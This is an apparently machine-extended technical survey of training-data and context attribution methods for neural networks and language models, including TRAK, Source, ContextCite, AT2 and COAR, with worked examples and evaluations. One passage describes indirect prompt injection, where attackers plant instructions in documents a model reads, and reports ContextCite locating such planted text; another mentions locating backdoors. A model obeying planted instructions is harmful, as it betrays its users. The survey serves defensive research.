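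The four training examples in the earlier datamodel illustration had weights of 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.6. Adding the weights in each subset gives predictions of 2.0 (first and second examples), 1.3 (second and third), 0.6 (first and fourth) and −0.1 (third and fourth). Suppose the models trained on these subsets have average outputs of 3.1, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2. The predicted ranking swaps the second and third subsets but is otherwise correct, so the rank correlation is 0.8.

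The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is computed separately for each target, which makes it a stricter test than the pooled correlation of over 0.99 for datamodels, which came partly from differences between easy and hard images. But the LDS is based on rank correlation, so it would not change if all of a method's scores were a thousand times too large. A method with a high LDS is good at ranking training subsets by the outputs they will lead to, but it may not correctly predict whether removing a given group of examples will push a margin below zero.

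### Approximating the network by a logistic regression

Logistic regression answers a yes-or-no question from a list of numbers called features. It multiplies each feature by a parameter and adds up the results. This sum is the log-odds of "yes", which the model converts into a probability.

A neural network's output is a complicated function of its parameters, so TRAK replaces it with a straight-line approximation around the values that training arrived at:

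$$f(z;\theta)\approx f(z;\theta^\star)+\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)^\top(\theta-\theta^\star)$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$, like the sum in a logistic regression, with the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)$ as the features. Each feature of a picture measures how much the network's output for that picture would change if one parameter changed slightly. Two pictures are similar if the same parameter changes affect their outputs in the same way. The "after kernel" in the method's name is this measure of similarity, computed after training.

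This is a large simplification because the approximation is accurate only near $\theta^\star$, and a network trained from scratch on half the data usually ends up at very different parameter values. TRAK therefore assumes only that a linear model with these features would respond to missing data roughly as the network does, not that it approximates the retrained network itself. That assumption needs experimental support, which is one reason the LDS matters so much in this work.

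### Turning many classes into one yes-or-no question

CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has a thousand, whereas the logistic regression above distinguishes only two outcomes. Park and colleagues got around this through their choice of output. Let $p$ be the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and define

$$f(z;\theta)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the log-odds of the correct class against all the others combined. Solving for $p$ gives $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, so the usual training loss, $-\log p$, equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$. This is the loss of a logistic regression that predicts whether the network chooses the correct class, where the right answer is always "yes". It takes the same form for any number of classes.

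For example, if the logits are 3 for the correct class and 1 and 0 for two others, the correct class has probability 0.84 and $f$ is about 1.69. The margin used in *Datamodels* is 3 − 1 = 2.

The same approach works for a language model, which generates text by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. Each choice is a classification problem with very many classes.

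### Random projection

The logistic regression still has one feature for each of the network's parameters. For a network with five million parameters, storing one gradient for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take about a terabyte, at four bytes per number. The attribution formula also requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per feature.

TRAK reduces each gradient to $k$ numbers, typically a few thousand. Each new number is a random weighted sum of all the entries in the original gradient. If $P$ is the matrix of random weights, the new features are

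$$\phi(z)=P^\top\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)$$

A theorem by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss guarantees that, with high probability, a random projection approximately preserves the inner products between vectors, apart from a constant factor. Training examples with similar gradients therefore still have similar features after the projection. With $k = 4{,}000$, the features of all 50,000 images take up 0.8 gigabytes, and the matrix to invert has 16 million entries instead of 25 trillion.

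The number of features, $k$, can't exceed the number of training examples, or the matrix has no inverse. The projection also takes substantial computation because it combines millions of gradient entries for every training example. The lab's software library includes custom code to speed up the projection on graphics processors, and outside researchers have reused that code.

### The attribution formula

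Pregibon's formula estimates how much one training example contributes to a logistic regression's output without fitting the regression again. It takes a single step of Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where the new minimum would be if the example were missing. In the notation of Park and colleagues, where $x_i$ is the feature list of training example $i$, $x$ that of the target and $p_i$ the probability of the correct answer for example $i$, the estimate is

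$$\tau_{\text{NS}}(z)_i=\frac{x^\top(X^\top RX)^{-1}x_i}{1-x_i^\top(X^\top RX)^{-1}x_i\,p_i(1-p_i)}\,(1-p_i)$$

The matrix $X$ contains the features of all training examples, and $R$ gives each example the weight $p_i(1-p_i)$. The denominator is the leverage correction that gave the correct result for removing the number 30 in the least-squares example.

TRAK uses the projected gradients as features and leaves out both $R$ and the denominator. If $\Phi$ is the matrix of all the training examples' projected gradients $\phi_i$, the score from one network is

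$$\tau(z)_i=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Leaving out the denominator makes little difference for most examples. The leverages add up to the number of features, so with 4,000 features and 50,000 images, the average leverage is only 8%. Leaving out $R$ is a bigger change, but a trained network assigns most training images a probability close to 1, so their weights in $R$ are nearly zero, which can make the matrix hard to invert.

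The result closely resembles an influence function. The factor $(1-p_i)\phi_i$ is the negative of the projected gradient of the training loss on example $i$, and $\Phi^\top\Phi$ takes the place of the Hessian. Unlike a deep network's Hessian, this matrix can't have negative eigenvalues. A positive score means the example raises the output, so removing it should lower the output.

### Averaging and thresholding

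The gradients come from one particular network, which depends on its random seed. TRAK therefore repeats the calculation for $M$ trained networks, each with its own gradients and random projection. It averages the factor $1-p_i$ over the networks, separately averages the rest of the formula, and multiplies the two averages:

$$\tau_{\text{avg}}(z)_i=\Big[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\big(1-p_i^{(m)}\big)\Big]\Big[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\phi^{(m)}(z)^\top\big(\Phi^{(m)\top}\Phi^{(m)}\big)^{-1}\phi_i^{(m)}\Big]$$

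The last step is soft thresholding, which moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets to zero any score that would otherwise change sign. It serves the same purpose as the L1 penalty in datamodels.

A one-dimensional case shows the whole calculation. Suppose each projected gradient is a single number. The target's feature is 2, and three training examples have features of 1, 2 and −1. The network gives them correct-class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is then just 1² + 2² + (−1)² = 6, and the results are as follows:

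| Training example | Calculation | Score | After a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, probability 0.9 | 2 × 1 ÷ 6 × 0.1 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Feature 2, probability 0.6 | 2 × 2 ÷ 6 × 0.4 | 0.267 | 0.217 |
| Feature −1, probability 0.5 | 2 × (−1) ÷ 6 × 0.5 | −0.167 | −0.117 |

The first example has little effect because the network already fits it well. The second gets the highest score because it has a large feature with the same sign as the target's, and the network's prediction for it is uncertain. The third moves the output in the opposite direction.

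Pregibon's full formula gives 0.17, 4.71 and −0.95 for the same three examples. The signs and ranking are the same, but the sizes are very different. The gap is unusually large here because one of only three examples supplies most of the curvature, but it illustrates why TRAK scores are better for ranking examples than for predicting the exact size of a change.

Once the training examples' features are stored, TRAK can attribute a new prediction using only the gradient for that input and some matrix multiplication, whereas datamodels require a separate regression for each new input.

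### Speed and accuracy

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with other methods on small networks trained on CIFAR-10, larger ones trained on ImageNet, and the language model BERT, trained to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They measured each method's LDS and its computing time on one A100 graphics processor. Influence functions, TracIn and measures of similarity between internal activations were fast but scored low. Datamodels and Feldman and Zhang's estimate scored much higher when given enough trained networks, but were very slow.

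TRAK was 100 to 1,000 times faster than methods with comparable scores. The datamodels in this comparison were fitted to relatively few networks. Datamodels keep improving with more networks, and Park and colleagues describe them as an "oracle" that often requires too much computation to be practical.

Averaging over networks takes more computation than any other part of TRAK, so the group also tried replacing some of the networks with checkpoints, copies of a network's parameters saved at different points during training. Each test on CIFAR-10 used 100 sets of parameters. The LDS was about 0.36 when these came from 100 separate training runs and about 0.33 when they were checkpoints from five runs. Five training runs therefore gave most of the benefit of averaging, whereas fitting the original datamodels on half-size subsets took 300,000 networks.

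### What a score near 0.35 means

A rank correlation of 0.35 is low for a method meant to predict the effects of training data. If the predictions and outputs are roughly normally distributed, the method correctly predicts which of two random training subsets will produce the higher output about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Part of the shortfall comes from random seeds. In the earlier example, noise limited even a perfect method to a correlation of 0.29 with single networks. Averaging five networks for each subset raises that limit only to about 0.56. The actual limit depends on the dataset and the network.

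This also makes it hard to compare scores between studies. The rank correlation of 0.32 for CIFAR-10 datamodels used the outputs of single networks, which is a much harder test than the averages over five networks used for TRAK's 0.33 to 0.36. TRAK's slightly higher scores therefore don't show that it is more accurate.

A method with a modest LDS can still find the most important training examples. Suppose 20 training images each raise a target's output by 0.1, while 10,000 others each change it by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. Across random halves of the data, the combined effect of the 10,000 images varies more than that of the 20. A method that identified the 20 perfectly and ignored the rest would make predictions that had a correlation of only about 0.41 with the actual outputs, even without any noise from random seeds. But removing the 20 images would lower the output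 by 2, ten times as much as removing 20 of the helpful images with small effects. A method that predicts poorly on random halves of the data might therefore be good enough for someone who wants to find and remove the main causes of a prediction.

This may also help explain why the correlation between TRAK scores and datamodel weights on CIFAR-10 was only 0.26. Both are noisy, and most training images have very small effects, so the two methods could agree about the most important images and disagree about thousands of others. Still, the correlation is too low for TRAK scores to serve as low-compute estimates of individual datamodel weights.

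### An outside comparison

In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) used their own software to compare TRAK with eight other efficient methods. They left out datamodels and Shapley values, which require too much retraining. Their first test used 5,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits and two classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network.

On the logistic regression, most versions of influence functions did best, both on the LDS and at predicting the effect of removing a single image. TRAK matched them when it averaged over 10 or 50 models but did worse with only one. This is expected because influence functions work well for such models and TRAK's linear approximation has no advantage.

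On the neural network, TRAK with 50 models had the highest LDS, and most of the other methods did much worse than before. None of the methods could predict the effect of removing a single image. Variation between random seeds makes that effect very hard to measure, so the failure could come from the reference values as well as the methods.

Deng and colleagues then tried larger networks: an image classifier with about five million parameters, a model that generates music, and one that generates text in the style of Shakespeare. The influence-function methods ran out of time or memory. TRAK was the only method with a clearly useful LDS, and only when it averaged over several models. It was also the only method clearly better than chance at finding mislabelled images in a CIFAR-10 classifier's training set.

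These results support the lab's claims about TRAK, but they also show that the method needs "a handful of trained models." Developers who have already trained a model would have to train several more to get reliable scores, or hope that checkpoints from the original run are good enough. The models tested were also much smaller than commercial language models, with at most about 13 million parameters.

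### Removing the training pairs behind an image-caption match

CLIP is a model that learns to match images with captions. It converts each image and caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of matching pairs similar. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, but its training can be seen as classification. For each image, the model must pick the right caption from a batch, and for each caption, the right image. Park and colleagues could therefore use the log-odds of a correct match as the output to attribute.

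To test the scores, they chose image-caption pairs, removed the training pairs that TRAK ranked as most important for each, and trained CLIP again. The cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings, which can range from −1 to 1, fell by 0.36 on average. When they instead removed the training pairs whose embeddings were closest to the target's, the similarity fell by only 0.11.

The result is strong evidence that resemblance is a poor guide to what the model depends on, even though people naturally see nearest neighbours as relevant when explaining a match. The experiment also tests TRAK more directly than an LDS does, because it measures the effect of removing the highest-ranked examples.

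### Stating a fact and causing an answer

The same distinction matters for language models. In their 2023 conference talk, Park and colleagues used the example of a model that generates the statement that Lionel Messi won the World Cup in 2022. One training document reports that Messi led Argentina to its first title in 36 years at Qatar 2022. Another mentions that he moved to Barcelona at 13. The first document clearly supports the statement, but that alone doesn't show that the model's output depended on it.

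The group measured the difference on FTRACE-TREx, a dataset for fact tracing, the task of finding the training documents that state a fact the model has produced. The dataset marks the documents that state each fact. The model was mT5, a language model with 300 million parameters.

TRAK did worse at this task than BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42, compared with 0.77 for BM25. This measure is 1 if the first correct document is always at the top of the list and 0.5 if it is always second.

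For each method, the group then removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model, and tested it on the same facts. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy by 34%, compared with only 10% for keyword search. Even removing the documents that actually state the facts reduced accuracy by only 12% according to the preprint, or 16.5% according to the talk.

A model can sometimes give the right answer without needing a training sentence that states it. It might infer a person's nationality from their birthplace and the teams they played for, or produce an answer because it is common in similar sentences. Removing the explicit statement then changes little, and the most influential documents might not mention the fact at all.

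TRAK is therefore a poor way to find a source to check an answer against, and keyword search is a poor way to learn why the model gave that answer. The lab's 2024 tutorial calls these two purposes corroborative and predictive attribution. The blog post *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left* draws the same contrast for TrackStar, a later method that builds on ideas from TracIn and TRAK. Keyword search can be better at finding literal evidence, while TrackStar looks for examples that affect the model.

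But TRAK succeeded only partly here, because the model still gave most of its correct answers after the documents TRAK ranked highest were removed from the training set. Many other documents in the set may have supported the same answers, or TRAK may have missed some of the important ones.

### Attributing images made by diffusion models

A diffusion model creates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it in each of many steps. Such models sometimes reproduce training images almost exactly, which raises privacy and copyright questions. Data attribution could help trace a generated picture back to the training images that shaped it.

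TRAK's derivation doesn't carry over directly to diffusion models. A generated image has no correct class, so there are no log-odds to attribute, and the model produces the image over many denoising steps. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) attributes each step separately, because the training images that influence the general layout may differ from those that influence the details. A single list of scores for the finished image would mix these influences. The method builds on datamodels and TRAK to compute the scores for each step efficiently.

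Other researchers soon tested many variations of the attribution calculation on diffusion models. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) used models trained to generate small photographs and faces, and a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to produce artworks. Some variations with no theoretical justification had a much higher LDS than earlier methods, and also did better when the researchers removed the highest-ranked images and retrained the models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that theoretical assumptions may lead to worse attribution for models whose loss is not convex.

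TRAK's derivation relies on assumptions that deep networks don't satisfy, and its success on classifiers may owe as much to choices that happen to work as to the theory behind them. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) analyses why TRAK is difficult to apply to diffusion models and derives a new score from the way these models work. It reports a consistently higher LDS than existing methods on three image datasets. Papers on the subject are still appearing, such as *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026).

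### Approximate unrolling

TRAK and influence functions use the parameters of trained networks and largely ignore how training produced them. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed Source, a rival method that accounts for the training process.

Source is based on unrolling, which treats training as one long calculation and follows an example's effect through it. The example has a weight of $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon = 0$ means normal training and $\epsilon = -1$ means the example is absent. Each time the example appears in a batch, a small change in $\epsilon$ slightly changes the update to the parameters, which then affects every later update. The derivative of the final parameters with respect to $\epsilon$ adds up all these effects.

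The difference from influence functions is easiest to see with a single parameter. Suppose the loss has constant curvature $h$, each training step has size $\eta$, and the example contributes the same gradient $g$ at every step. After $K$ steps, the derivative of the parameter with respect to $\epsilon$ is

$$\frac{d\theta_K}{d\epsilon}=-\frac{g}{h}\Big[1-(1-\eta h)^K\Big]$$

The influence function is the first part, $-g/h$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and 100 steps, the bracket is almost exactly 1 if $h = 1$, so the two methods agree. But if the loss is nearly flat, with $h = 0.001$, the bracket is about 0.01. Training has barely begun to move the parameter in response to the example, so the influence function overestimates the effect a hundredfold. Deep networks have many nearly flat directions, and developers usually stop training before it converges.

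Exact unrolling needs the network's parameters at every training step, which take up about 200 gigabytes for a network with five million parameters trained for 10,000 steps. Source instead divides training into a few segments and assumes the gradients and curvature stay roughly constant within each one. It then applies a formula like the one above to each segment and combines the results. Bae and colleagues used only six checkpoints in their experiments.

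Source can also handle training in several stages. Suppose developers train a model on one dataset and then on another, and want to know the effect of an example from the first. Training on the second dataset may have partly erased what the model learned from the first. Influence functions assume that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets together and cannot represent the order of training, whereas Source can assign each stage its own segment.

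Bae and colleagues adopted the LDS as one of their two main tests. In the other, they removed the highest-ranked training examples and checked whether retrained models changed their predictions. They report that Source outperformed existing methods on both tests, in tasks that included image classification and language modelling, especially when a model had not converged or had been trained in several stages. They developed Source themselves, but the results are plausible because its advantage is largest where the assumptions of influence functions are least realistic.

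Another potential advantage of full unrolling is that it can capture the effect of batch order, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out. Attribution could then apply to one particular training run, whereas TRAK and the LDS deal with averages over many runs.

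## 2024 to 2025: attributing language-model answers to sources in the context

Many language-model answers depend on the context, which is text supplied along with the question, such as the news articles a search assistant retrieves before it replies. The effect of the context is much easier to measure than that of training data, because researchers can hide part of it and run the same model again. Retraining a large model thousands of times to explain one answer is infeasible.

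*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents the lab's method for attributing a language model's answers to sources in its context. It defines context attribution as finding the parts of the context that led a model to generate a particular statement. The method works much like datamodels. It hides random parts of the context, records the model's output, and fits a sparse linear surrogate whose weights are the attribution scores.

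This method requires no retraining, so random seeds no longer matter. A trained model assigns the same probability to a given statement every time it receives the same text, so every change in that probability comes from hiding parts of the context. The surrogate's errors come only from its linear form and the limited number of measurements.

### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call each part of the context a source. A source can be a document, a paragraph or a word, but is usually a sentence. The procedure is as follows:

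1. Split the context into $d$ sources and choose a statement from the model's answer.
2. Create random versions of the context, called ablations, by keeping each source with probability 1/2 and deleting the rest.
3. Give the model each version, together with the question and the part of the original answer before the statement.
4. Record the probability that the model would continue with exactly the original statement.
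5. Fit a linear function that predicts the logit of this probability from which sources were present.

The model doesn't write a new answer in step 4. It only computes how likely the original statement would have been, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $v_i$ is 1 when source $i$ is present and 0 when it is hidden, and $p(v)$ is the recorded probability, the surrogate is

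$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i v_i$$

Suppose hiding one sentence lowers the probability of the statement from 0.8 to 0.1. The logit falls from log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, a drop of 3.58. If the sentence had the same effect no matter which other sentences were hidden, its score would be 3.58. Otherwise the score is roughly its average effect when about half of the other sentences are hidden. Applying the score to the full context is an extrapolation, as it is with datamodels fitted to half-size training sets.

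Like the margin in datamodels, the logit suits a linear function better than the probability does. But scores for different statements are hard to compare, because the logit of a long statement can change by a large amount. If hiding a source lowers the probability of each of 20 tokens from 0.9 to 0.5, the logit of the whole statement falls by about 12. In randomly chosen examples with the language model Llama-3-8B, the highest score was 34.3 for one sentence of a news summary and 1.82 for the answer to a question about a musician.

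### Why 32 ablations can be enough

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite fitted its surrogate to only 32 ablations. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but the L1 penalty makes the problem solvable if most weights are close to zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid each sentence of the context in turn and counted it as relevant if hiding it changed the probability of the model's statement by a factor of at least two. Only a few sentences were relevant to a typical statement, even in long contexts. In the Antarctica example, two sentences were relevant, and the effect of hiding both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

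If $k$ of the $d$ sources are relevant, a known result about sparse regression implies that roughly $k\log d$ ablations are needed, up to a constant factor. Going from 100 sentences to 10,000 therefore only doubles the number of ablations. Doubling the number of relevant sentences also doubles it, so a statement that draws on much of the context takes more computation to attribute.

The group estimates that 32 ablations require 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. The ablations can run in parallel, and the same ones can be used to attribute every statement in the answer. A user can also request attribution only for answers that look doubtful.

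### How well the scores predict the effect of hiding text

The main evaluation used Llama-3-8B and a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA asks questions about whole Wikipedia articles, which had 166 sentences on average and as many as 872. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document. CNN DailyMail contains news articles for the model to summarise.

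Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures. The first is how much the logarithm of the statement's probability fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, its logarithm falls by 2.08. The second is the linear datamodeling score, which they computed from new random ablations instead of retrained models.

They compared ContextCite with four alternatives:

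- hiding one sentence at a time (leave-one-out)
- the model's average attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token
- the size of the gradient with respect to each source
- similarity in meaning between each source and the statement.

With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all the baselines on both measures, and it improved with more ablations. Leave-one-out is the best possible method for finding the single most important sentence, since it measures exactly the effect being tested, but it needs one pass per sentence, which means hundreds of passes for some of the Wikipedia articles. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

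ContextCite also beat a smaller set of alternatives on Llama-3-70B, the largest model tested. The method was less accurate at predicting the effect of hiding individual words. A statement may depend on many words, and deleting one can change what nearby words mean.

### Checking answers, pruning the context and finding planted text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first used ContextCite to help a model check its own answers. If the sentences that led to a statement don't support it, the statement may be wrong. The group tested Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and another 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of Google queries paired with Wikipedia articles. They showed the model the highest-scoring sources for each answer and asked whether those sources supported the conclusion that the answer was correct. The model's confidence in "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones much better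 when it saw these sources than when it saw the whole context. ContextCite used 256 ablations per answer in this test, eight times as many as the main evaluation needed.

The second application prunes the context. The model answers once, ContextCite finds the sources it used, and the model answers again with only those sources. Answers improved on both datasets, which is surprising because the model had already used the same sources in its first answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that models sometimes find the right passage but misinterpret it because of irrelevant text elsewhere in the context. Pruning can correct these errors, but not errors that come from relying on the wrong passage.

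The last application concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. If the instructions change the answer, they should receive a high score. In its earlier work on backdoors, the lab likewise looked for planted training images by their strong effect on the output.

| Attack | Model | Cases | Planted text ranked first | Planted text in top three |
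|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instructions | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Optimised string of characters | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Instructions inside an optimised string | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

The paper's summary figure of more than 95% is about right for all the cases combined, but most of those cases come from one attack. More importantly, every answer has a highest-scoring sentence, even when nobody has tampered with the text. The figures therefore show that ContextCite can locate an injection in a poisoned document, but not that it can tell poisoned documents from clean ones, so a person still has to read the sentences it ranks highest.

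ContextCite probably made a correct attribution in one case that looked like a failure. An article about a town in New York State contained a planted string, and Phi-3-mini refused to summarise the article. ContextCite gave its highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, rather than to the string. The model still refused when the group removed the string, so the sentence about the protester was the more likely cause of the refusal.

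### Cheaper methods for longer contexts

Running a model many times over a long document takes a lot of computation, and several groups have tried to reduce it. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by reusing earlier calculations, testing large blocks of text before smaller ones, and substituting a smaller model for the original. *TracLLM* (2025) adapts several existing attribution methods to long contexts and searches step by step for the texts behind an output. It can be used, for example, to investigate prompt injections after an attack.

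*AttnTrace* (2025) reports that the TracLLM experiments showed ContextCite performs less well on long contexts, but that TracLLM takes hundreds of seconds to trace one response. AttnTrace instead uses attention weights, which a model already computes as it generates an answer.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents the lab's AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which was designed to avoid new ablations for each answer. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own weights over the earlier tokens. ContextCite's comparison had averaged these weights across heads, which worked for some models and failed for others.

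Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. One attention head in Phi-3.5-mini put high weight on the distances 27, 21 and 25 yards, all of which appeared in the answer. Two others put high weight on apparently unrelated words, so averaging across heads mixes the useful head's weights with theirs.

AT2 learns how much to rely on each head. If $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $s$, averaged over the tokens of the statement, the source's score is

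$$w(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are the same for every question. To find them, the group performed 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 training examples, then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the total score of the remaining sources and the logit of the statement's probability.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 passes through the model, as many as ContextCite needs to attribute 2,000 answers at 32 ablations each. After that, each new attribution takes less than half the time of a single pass. AT2 therefore saves computation for a service that attributes many answers from the same model, but not for someone who wants to examine a few. Using AT2 with a different model requires learning new coefficients.

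On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each answer with many ablations, and better than averaging the heads or using gradients. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task being tested, which suggests that mostly the same heads are useful across tasks.

Pruning the context with AT2 also improved answers on HotpotQA more than pruning it with the 32-ablation surrogate did. AT2 had some advantage here because its coefficients came from HotpotQA's training questions.

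The group also used AT2 to attribute a reasoning model's final answers to parts of the reasoning it writes out before answering, again with results comparable to those from ablations. This can show which steps an answer depended on, but not whether those steps were sound.

### Ablating parts of the model

Earlier in 2024, the lab used the same approach to study a model's internal parts. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduced COAR (component attribution via regression). A component can be an attention head, a row of a weight matrix, or a convolutional filter, which detects a small visual pattern.

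COAR sets the weights of a random 5% or 10% of the components to zero, records the margin on one image, and repeats this many times. It then fits a linear function that predicts the margin from which components were left intact. The fit has no L1 penalty and uses far more measurements than ContextCite does:

| Model | Training data | Components | Ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 50,000 |
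| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 82,944 | 200,000 |

In all three cases, the predictions correlated strongly with the results of new ablations, and more strongly than the predictions of four other methods did. One of those methods, leave-one-out, measures each component's effect only while the rest of the model is intact.

Shah and colleagues then used the scores to edit models without further training. Zeroing selected components corrected individual errors, made a classifier "forget" a class, and improved accuracy on groups of images that the model had handled badly. They also located backdoors and made a model less vulnerable to misleading text in images. The scores predict the effect of zeroing a component, which differs slightly from removing it because the remaining components receive inputs they never received in training. Part of the measured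 effect may come from that disruption.

### Repeated facts and facts that work together

Redundancy is a problem for context attribution, as it is for datamodels. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the linear surrogate to fail when many sources contain the same information.

Suppose two sentences matter to a statement whose logit is either 2 (a probability of 88%) or −2 (12%). In one case the sentences repeat the same fact and either is enough. In the other they contain different facts and the model needs both. With each sentence present half the time, the best linear fit predicts the following:

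| Sentences present | Either is enough: actual | Either is enough: predicted | Both needed: actual | Both needed: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Neither | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The two sentences get a weight of 2 each, whether the model needs both or either is enough. These weights correctly identify the sentences as important, but they don't indicate whether the model would still make the statement if one were removed. Leave-one-out can distinguish the cases, since it gives each sentence a score of 4 in the first and 0 in the second.

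Each copy of a fact gets less weight as the number of copies grows, as with near-identical training images in datamodels. With $n$ copies, each gets $4/2^{\,n-1}$, which is 1 for three copies but less than 0.01 for ten. The L1 penalty would normally reduce each of those ten weights to zero. Real contexts often contain repetition because search systems retrieve overlapping passages. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds near-copies of retrieved passages to prompts and finds that methods that score each passage by its separate effect fail.

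Statements that combine facts are usually easier to attribute. In one HotpotQA example, the model named a musician who had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The four sources ContextCite scored highest, all between 1.46 and 1.82, covered the album, its release date and his work with the band. A reader could therefore find all the necessary evidence, but couldn't tell from the scores that each fact was indispensable.

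Representing such combinations requires a richer surrogate. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits decision trees to the outputs of ablated prompts and then extracts the important interactions. When several inputs interact, smaller groups of the same inputs usually have effects too, which narrows the search. The method reconstructed model outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately, and it needed a tenth as many model passes as its predecessor, which took tens of thousands.

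Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, criticise surrogate methods for having no guarantee of accuracy. They prove that an algorithm can estimate every leave-one-out effect to within a chosen error if the output changes smoothly enough as the text is gradually suppressed. The number of model evaluations depends on the chosen error, not on the length of the prompt. They tested the algorithm on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. However, even exact leave-one-out scores would be zero for both copies of a repeated fact.

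ContextCite has a simpler safeguard. A user can set aside a few ablations and check whether the surrogate predicts them. This takes little compute and tests the surrogate on the particular answer. A poor fit would be a reason to distrust the scores, though it would not show which sources were repeated.

Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. ContextCite may also find no source for a statement that follows from an earlier part of the answer. If a model takes a birth year from the context and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the first sentence stays in the answer during the ablations, so the age still follows from it when the birth year is deleted from the context.

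Conversations with AI agents contain many such chains, and *Tokengeist* (2026) traces them by applying attribution methods recursively. In its tests, ContextCite used 64 ablations on conversations with a median of 77 sentences, and gave only a small set of sources nonzero scores. *Tokengeist* attributes this to having fewer ablations than sentences. But the Antarctica example had a good fit despite the same shortage, so the problem is more likely that each statement depends on more of the conversation.

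### Facts the model already knows

If a language model knows a fact from training and can state it without help from the context, ContextCite gives a low score even to a sentence that states the fact outright. For example, Llama-3-8B correctly answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, but the highest score for any sentence in his Wikipedia article was only 0.039, which corresponds to a change of about 4% in the odds of the statement. The model may already have known his party, or the article may have mentioned it too often for any one sentence to matter, and the score alone doesn't show which.

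In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned models on documents and then supplied passages from the same documents as context. They compared how four methods, including ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the two rankings, where 1 means identical, was 0.42 for ContextCite on Llama 3 8B and between 0.36 and 0.43 for the others. They also adapted the scores to label each passage as new to the model or already learned, and concluded that none of the methods could distinguish the two.

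They regard the change in rankings as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whatever the model has learned. Under the lab's definition, however, a low score is correct if the model would have written the same statement without the passage, because the passage did not cause it. Still, a reader who sees a low score can't tell whether the passage is irrelevant, is repeated elsewhere or contains information the model had already learned, and might discard useful evidence.

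### What a citation can establish

Corroborative and predictive attribution can give different results for supplied text, as they can for training data. When a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, ContextCite should find the misread sentence, while a search for supporting evidence might correctly find nothing. The lab's method for checking answers combines the two by first finding the causes of a statement and then checking whether they support it. *SelfCite* (2025) describes a simple way to turn ContextCite scores into citations, but someone still needs to check whether the cited text supports the statement.

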